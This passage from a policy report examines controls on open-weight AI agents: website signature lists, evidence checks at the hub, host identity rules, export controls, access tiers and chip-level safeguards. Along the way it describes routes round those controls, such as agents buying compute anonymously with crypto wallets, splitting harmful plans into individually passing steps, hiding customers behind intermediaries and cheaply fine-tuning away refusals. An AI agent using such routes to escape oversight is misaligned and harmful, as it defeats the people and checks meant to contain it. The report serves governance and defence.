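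Small senders had complained about such power before 2024. The programmer Carlos Fenollosa gave up running a personal mail server in 2022, after 23 years, because large providers kept rejecting or hiding its messages even though it used the recommended standards. Fenollosa blamed them for blocking whole ranges of network addresses over abuse from a few, and called the result an oligopoly. One person's experience doesn't show how common the problem is, but a self-hosted agent with a clean record could easily be treated the same way.

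The comparison between email and agents is weakest where an agent can choose whom to deal with. A sender who wants to reach a Gmail user has to satisfy Google because nobody else can deliver to that inbox, but an agent that wants to buy a kettle can try another shop if the first one refuses it.

### Three tiers of shared rules

Gmail's rules apply only to its own service, while agents will often deal with one another under several sets of rules, or none. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) divides deployments into three tiers according to the minimum governance that the interacting agents can be assumed to share. The Gradient Institute prepared the report for the Australian government, and it appears under the name of Australia's AI Safety Institute.

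Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer runs its own claims-processing system. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Reid and colleagues conclude that at each step the organisation that deployed the agent has less power over the controls.

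The table applies their tiers to the kinds of control discussed so far.

| Tier | Controls that remain | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Choosing the model and tools, reading all the logs, stopping any agent | The organisation that runs the agents, with its model developer and host |
| Federated governance | Conditions of entry, shared records, suspension or expulsion | The marketplace or its members together; each member can still stop its own agents |
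| Open environments | Checking signatures, limiting or refusing requests, demanding evidence before an action | Each service for itself, or a network such as Cloudflare for its customers; each organisation can also restrict its own agents |

Open weights change little in the insurer's system, because the insurer can stop its agents whichever model they use. In a marketplace, a self-hosted agent has to follow the rules only while membership is worth more to its owner than breaking them, and on the open web nobody can make it join any such system.

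Cloudflare's list makes part of the open web work more like a federated system. Thousands of unrelated websites apply much the same conditions of entry, and an agent that breaks them can lose access to many sites at once. However, Cloudflare wrote those conditions; the websites didn't negotiate them among themselves.

### Evidence at the point of action

An admitted agent may still do something harmful. The evidence checks that *Governing Actions, Not Agents* proposes would apply to each high-risk act, whichever agent attempts it. In one of the paper's two examples, a medical agent wants to prescribe a controlled drug:

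1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central program, the hub, gives this request a random identifier and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent collects signed statements from the patient-records system, a service that checks for drug interactions and the authority that licenses prescribers. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, makes sure nothing is missing, and applies a fixed rule. If the patient is under 18, for example, it refuses.
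4. If the request passes, the hub either carries out the act or gives the agent a permit for that act alone. It records the decision in a log that outsiders can check for tampering.

The agent can't forge the statements because it doesn't have the other parties' private keys. It also can't reuse a statement from an earlier request, because the identifier wouldn't match. It can't prescribe by itself, wherever it runs.

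This design is largely untested. The paper offers a working prototype and a second example, about releasing software. It reports no measurements of how many harmful acts the system stopped, how many legitimate ones it refused, or how much delay it added. It also acknowledges that a source of evidence may be wrong or compromised, and that an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each pass the system's checks.

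Choosing the source of evidence can be difficult too. In the earlier invented example, Copy Desk posted 40 fake reviews for a hotel owner. The review site could demand a signed booking record, but a record from the hotel would be worthless because the hotel ordered the fraud. A card company's statement that the guest had paid would be much better evidence. The owner would then have to pay for 40 false stays and would lose at least the card fees on each. But honest guests who paid in cash could no longer post reviews.

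### Known agents with hidden users

A website may trust the company that runs an agent service without trusting each of its thousands of customers, so a trusted agent may be working for someone the website would refuse. Lee and Becker call this the problem of transitive trust. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same problem, that websites see the intermediary but no longer see the user.

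Suppose a shared agent has 100,000 customers and 50 of them post fake reviews. If the review site can identify only the agent, it has to tolerate the 50 or turn away the other 99,950 as well. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a partial remedy that Cloudflare has introduced, a "Hashed User ID". This code stands for one account at the agent service, so a website can act against that account alone. The code should work well against careless offenders, but a determined one can open another account, so the agent service still has to check its customers, as a bank does.

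Requests are harder to trace when they pass through more agents. Copy Desk could hire a respectable agent to post the reviews, and the site would see that agent's signature. Web Bot Auth lets several parties sign the same request, but Meunier and Major note that a second signature shows only that someone forwarded the request, not that the first party authorised it. *terms.txt* (2026) lists a standard delegation token among the pieces still missing. Even with such a token, a dishonest intermediary could omit the customer it was working for.

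*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that in companies' internal systems, identity checks work only when an agent presents itself, and uncontrolled agents are the least likely to do so.

### Services that admit anyone

Many small services won't check signatures, or will accept agents that larger ones refuse. A small shop, for example, may simply want the sale. Cost is a lesser obstacle, since the prototype for *terms.txt* checks signatures and issues receipts in about 550 lines of code, and even Cloudflare's free plan lets a website block agents.

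How much a lax service matters depends on what the agent needs. If it wants to post fake reviews on a popular site, that site's checks protect its readers whatever other sites do. If it needs a general resource such as an email account or a rented server, one lax supplier may be enough, just as one willing block builder was enough to keep Tornado Cash transactions going through. Refusal therefore works best for things with few substitutes, such as card payments or delivery to a Gmail inbox. It does little to stop self-hosted agents from trading with one another, since none of them has to require a signature.

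### Power over the lists

A list that can keep out dangerous agents can also keep out competitors and newcomers. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (Agent Community, 2025), Nemethi accepted that signing solves a real problem but objected that the design let Cloudflare both judge agents and control their access. Nemethi also reported that, at the time, agents needed a certain volume of traffic to qualify and Cloudflare removed those that became inactive. Such rules favour large operators for reasons unrelated to safety.

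Cloudflare sells websites protection against bots, but it also has a commercial interest in bots because it runs a platform on which other companies build them. Its influence may be growing. Montti (2026), in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, reports that Google, Shopify and several browser makers support PACT, another Cloudflare protocol for deciding which agents to trust.

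Defenders can answer that the signing standard is open and separate from the list, so any website can check signatures itself and anyone can publish a rival list. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, a further draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), would help by giving agents a common format for describing their purpose and expected traffic. But operators will apply first to the list that gives them access to the most websites, which makes that list more useful to the next website. A few receivers still set the terms for email senders, even though email also has open standards.

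Lee and Becker doubt that their system will reach people who can't safely identify themselves. A dissident and a fraudster may both have good reasons to hide, and a website that refuses unidentified software will block both of their agents. An independent appeals process would help operators whom Cloudflare rejects unfairly, but not people who can't safely apply.

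## Hosting companies, chips and export rules: controls that remain after weights are public

Websites can block an agent when it tries to use them. An agent running on a large open-weight model usually also depends on a hosting company, because few owners can afford the machines the largest models need. Most rent computing instead, so the agent still has an operator.

### How much work runs on hosts

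Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for other businesses, is one of the largest hosts to publish its volume. Its *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* reports more than 40 trillion tokens a day in July 2026, up from 15 trillion according to Quartz (2026). The July figure is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, but the comparison favors Fireworks because OpenAI's figure is more than three months older and leaves out ChatGPT. For scale, the ten models that OpenClaw agents used most on OpenRouter processed about 8.5 trillion tokens in a month, and Fireworks processes that many in about five hours.

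Open models also handle much of the traffic on services that let customers choose among models. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that they processed 56% of the tokens on the web-hosting company Vercel's AI Gateway in August 2026. Mozilla found that eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models that month had open weights, seven of them Chinese.

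No reliable figure exists for the whole market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, uses three specialist hosts (Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI) as a guide and calls all measurements of open-model use very imprecise. Amazon and Microsoft probably host a great deal too, but Lambert has not seen either company report open models separately from closed ones. None of these counts include models on people's own computers. The share of open-weight agents that run through a host is therefore unknown, though hosts clearly handle a large volume.

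What a host can learn depends on what it sells.

| Where the model runs | What the host can learn | What the host can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| On the servers of a company that answers requests to the model | The account, the payment method, and the requests and answers, unless it has promised not to keep them | The account, or the model for all its customers |
| On processors that the owner rents | The payment method, the computing load and the network connections | The machine |
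| With a seller that takes cryptocurrency and opens no accounts | A wallet address, and the requests unless sealed hardware hides them | Further requests from that wallet |
| On the owner's own computer | There is no host | Nothing |

The hosting company Fireworks knows most of its customers fairly well. More than 95% of its tokens come from models specialised on customers' own data, so its customers are mainly businesses that have given it records for a particular job. A host that does the fine-tuning can also refuse to remove a model's safeguards.

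The hosting company has less reason to look closely at small customers. Revenue of a billion dollars a year on 40 trillion tokens a day is about 7 cents per million tokens, if all the revenue comes from tokens. An agent that uses 100 million tokens a month would bring in about $7, and paying a person to check who owns it would cost more.

A host also controls only its own machines, and any number of companies can serve the same published weights. If k hosts offer a model and each turns a given customer away with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one accepts is

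1 − q^k

If 20 hosts each independently refuse a customer 90% of the time, the customer still has an 88% chance of finding one that accepts. Refusals would be much more effective if the hosts shared a blacklist or had to obey the same law, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

### Sellers without accounts

Some sellers don't ask customers to identify themselves. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) names Venice.ai, which sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without accounts, and Phala, whose team built Spore.fun, as a source of sealed computing. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can therefore already buy its own access to a model.

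Hu and Long give no figures for the size of either business, and neither is among the three hosts Lambert uses to gauge the market. Both are probably much smaller than Fireworks. If so, they are less of a concern for a market-wide crash, which would take a great many agents. They could still enable fraud, since even a small seller could supply enough computing for a lot of scam messages.

Hu and Long call such computing "unstoppable", which seems too strong. Venice.ai is a company that can block a wallet or withdraw a model. If it rents processors, their owner can cut off the whole service. But a blocked customer can make a new wallet in seconds at almost no cost, so blocking wallets one at a time would achieve very little.

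### Identity rules for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that rent out computing to verify foreign customers' identities, much as banks do, and to collect details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. The proposal grew out of a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who used American servers. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

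Even if it were in force, it would leave large gaps. It would apply only to foreign customers, so an American fraudster would face no new check. It would also apply only to services that let customers run software they choose. Someone abroad who rented a bare server and loaded Kimi onto it would have to give a name, but someone who sent requests to a copy of Kimi the host had already installed probably would not.

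Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide, which it could do only because the models were closed.

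Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly favours attention to cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring over a narrow focus on denying people chips. One argument published in Just Security is that export controls on open models would oblige developers to find out who downloads them, which would destroy the point of open release. Identity checks at hosting companies avoid this objection because anyone can still download the weights.

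### Why Washington did not ban open models

American officials had considered acting against Chinese open models well before Kimi K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several ideas from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred American access without a licence. The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these ideas. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in June 2026, but that the administration held off to avoid friction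 with Beijing.

The argument became public after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that both complaints concerned theft and that the administration still defended open models in general. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising New York Times reporting, adds that officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese model makers.

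Most of the industry objected. Jensen Huang of Nvidia circulated an open letter defending open weights, and its signatories included Meta, Perplexity and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Nearly 200 startups wrote that they could not afford the leading closed models. One founder predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die", according to CEPA, a think tank. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of trying to get the government to eliminate their competition.

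Both sides had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals whose prices undercut theirs. The Decoder points out that Microsoft and Google, on the other side, sell access to open models. However, the same article reports that OpenAI later signed a letter against regulating open weights.

By August the administration had moved on to making American models more competitive. Its voluntary framework for testing models before release excluded open models and stated that nothing in it should restrict them once released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Industry pressure seems to have been the main reason, though Xi Jinping's visit, due in September, and the shortage of good American substitutes also seem to have contributed. Congress then advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of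 Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) lists Airbnb, which runs its few Chinese models only through approved American hosts, among the companies it would affect. Criminal groups would ignore a disclosure rule, and even an honest company might not know that a product it uses contains a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, warned that people can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without revealing its origin. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on a version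 of Kimi.

For containment, the abandoned order on hosts' liability was the most interesting of these ideas. It would have given hosts, like banks, a legal reason to examine what they run. It covered only Chinese models, though, and an owner could have avoided it by renting a server abroad. A ban on dealing with Moonshot might have done even less, because a host needs no help from Moonshot to run weights it has already downloaded. (Some newer licences do require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.)

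Tech Policy Press has published an argument for holding open models to the same duty to reduce risk as closed ones, a middle course between a ban and no rules. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making access to the American market depend on passing safety tests. Hosting companies would be the obvious place to enforce such a condition, since a government could forbid them to serve a model that had failed.

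### China's draft list and Europe's thresholds

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* explains that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

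Because of the exemption, the draft does nothing about copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people already have. A US rule from January 2025, since withdrawn, also exempted published weights while controlling certain closed ones.

Beijing does have influence over future releases. If it held them back, foreign owners would have to rely on existing Chinese models or on American ones such as Amazon Ergo, which was much further behind the closed models at its release. A Chinese decision to stop publishing weights might therefore do more to keep foreign owners from getting strong models than any American ban on using them. The draft does not go that far, though the House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to its best models.

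The European Union regulates open models mainly through their developers. Under the AI Act, the developer of an openly licensed general-purpose model can skip some of the documentation that other developers must provide. This exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. European Commission guidelines suggest that a model counts as general-purpose from about 10^23 operations (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

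A common rule of thumb for the amount of computing is

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations with about 16 trillion training tokens. A model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, would need about 62 trillion. Developers now commonly train on tens of trillions of tokens, so the large model is probably above the threshold and the small one below it.

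The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary and applies to both open and closed models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), it focuses on safeguards and documentation before release because developers can hardly monitor open models afterwards.

Gomes identifies a blind spot in the rules for people who modify models. They take on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the Commission's guidelines set that threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. Fine-tuning Kimi on a million tokens of examples, which could be enough to remove its refusals, would take about 6 × 10^17 operations. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is roughly five million times higher.

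### The case for keeping the most capable weights private

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, start from the principle that access to an AI system should narrow as its power to do harm grows. They propose three tiers:

- **Learning:** anyone may use these deliberately limited systems anonymously and download their weights.
- **Exploration:** researchers and businesses get stronger systems, with registration and monitoring that tighten as ability rises. Weights may be open or restricted.
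- **Frontier:** vetted organisations use the most capable systems under a recorded agreement, and nobody can download the weights.

A system's tier depends on four factors: its capability, its autonomy, the fields in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The system gets the highest tier that any of the four indicates. Declaring an educational purpose therefore couldn't put a dangerous model in the lowest tier.

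There are two arguments for closing the top tier. First, a developer can no longer intervene once the weights are public, as the release of Kimi showed. Second, tests of a released model reveal little about the versions other people make from it. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. People can merge, compress and re-upload such versions, and nobody has to test the results.

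Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. They argue that the lower tiers would keep most of the benefits of open weights, but concede that tiers would not eliminate misuse.

This argument is persuasive for a model that nobody has released yet, but it would be harder to put into practice. The tiers work only if every country with a capable laboratory adopts them, and in 2026 the strongest open models came from China. "Frontier" is also hard to define. If it means close to the current best, a dangerous model becomes eligible for download as soon as better ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous. Defining it as a fixed level of ability would restrict more and more ordinary models over time.

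Toh and Jain would move systems that can acquire resources or start other agents towards the top tier, even if their general ability is modest. But much of an agent's autonomy comes from its harness, which the owner can add later. A regulator could approve a small model for anonymous download and then have no control over whether somebody connects it to OpenClaw and a wallet.

### The case that restriction makes agents harder to govern

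Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves their use out of sight. Some people will turn to foreign hosts, informal copies or smuggled chips. A survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors. Assuming a price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 processors, enough for more than 80 clusters of the size Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3.

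Gomes thinks restriction would also be unfair. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI needs. Countries without them can still adapt a downloaded model to their own languages and institutions. Without that option, they would have to send their data to foreign companies.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than the argument about fairness. The survey covers office workers who break their employers' rules, so it doesn't show what criminals do when a government restricts weights. In the smuggling case, people evaded a hardware control, which is the kind Gomes prefers.

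A simple comparison shows how much displacement the argument needs. Suppose hosts detect and stop a share d of the harmful users of open models. If a government forbids hosts to serve those models, a share m of the harmful users carries on elsewhere. Before the ban 1 − d of them were active, so the ban makes matters worse only if

m > 1 − d

If hosts catch 30%, more than 70% would have to carry on elsewhere. Weekly use of Tornado Cash fell to about 28% of its earlier level after the sanctions, which suggests that restrictions can deter most ordinary users. But hackers kept using the mixer, and for people like them the share who carry on elsewhere, m, may be close to one. Gomes is probably right about the determined minority, who are the most important to contain, but too pessimistic about everyone else.

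### Putting the controls into chips

Gomes would put the checks in the processors, so that the checks apply no matter who owns the weights. The most ambitious design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), encloses an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks whether the chip's work obeys a set of rules. Many such chips together could prove that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing anything else about it. The chip's owner could set the rules, or a group of governments could set them jointly.

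For chips of this kind, or for the trusted execution environments described earlier, Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

1. The hardware keeps a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only as registered copies on approved hardware, which would prevent unauthorised cloning.
3. The hardware checks in with an oversight body at intervals. If it misses a check, it loses some of its capacity but keeps running.

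An offline chip could carry a licence that it checks locally and that someone renews periodically. Gomes wants an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to supervise the system.

Only parts of this exist. Companies already sell trusted execution environments, including the ones that Spore.fun used, but FlexHEG remains a proposal. TALOS, a prototype that stops people from cloning a sealed program, runs on two existing kinds of sealed hardware. Keyfort can move a sealed program between machines with 0.7 seconds of downtime, but that figure is for programs with up to 16 kilobytes of data, and Kimi's compressed weights take up almost 90 million times as much. Most sealed environments run on ordinary processors, and graphics processors were about 12 times faster on average in tests of DeepSeek models.

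Sealed hardware can also weaken supervision, because it hides the agent from its host. It helps a regulator only if the sealed program must meet the regulator's rules before it can run.

The second rule is also hard to apply to open weights. A developer can restrict a secret model to approved chips by encrypting it so that only those chips can read it, but published weights are ordinary files that will run on any machine with enough memory. To enforce the rule on Kimi, a chip would have to identify the model as it ran, even after somebody had altered it.

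Old chips will keep working for years too. If every new chip had the controls and the world's total computing power grew by a factor G each year, the share without controls after t years would be about

1 / G^t

If G is 2, old chips make up 12.5% of the world's computing after three years. Gomes reasonably takes comfort from this kind of decline and compares it with the gradual phasing out of leaded petrol. But that share would still be far more than a criminal group needs. Manufacturers have so far had little reason to cooperate, and Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than the engineering.

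### Which agents these controls can reach

Controls on hosts and chips have the most effect on models that need a data centre. An owner who wants to run Kimi K3.1 Pro at a useful speed needs dozens of specialised processors, which few companies design and make. Most owners will rent these processors, so a government could require hosts to check their customers' identities. Smuggled chips and foreign hosts would leave gaps, but using either adds to H, the hosting cost in the condition for leaving a boundary.

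The line between data-centre hardware and personal computers is not sharp. A rule aimed at data-centre processors would miss the kind of workstation that can run Amazon Ergo slowly.

Almost none of the controls described here apply to a model that fits on one gaming graphics card. Its owner doesn't need restricted chips or a hosting company that could identify them. The model will usually fall below the European threshold for systemic risk, and Toh and Jain's scheme might allow anyone to download it. Such models trail the best closed ones by about a year, so controls on data centres would only delay access to a given ability.

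Even if governments extended the hardware rules to gaming cards and laptops, Gomes's starting rules would not catch a small scam agent, because they record large training runs and restrict only the most capable models. To catch one, the chip in a private computer would have to detect that its owner was using an ordinary program for a scam, then report or block it. That would be much more intrusive than what Gomes proposes, and it would apply to every computer owner to find a few criminals.
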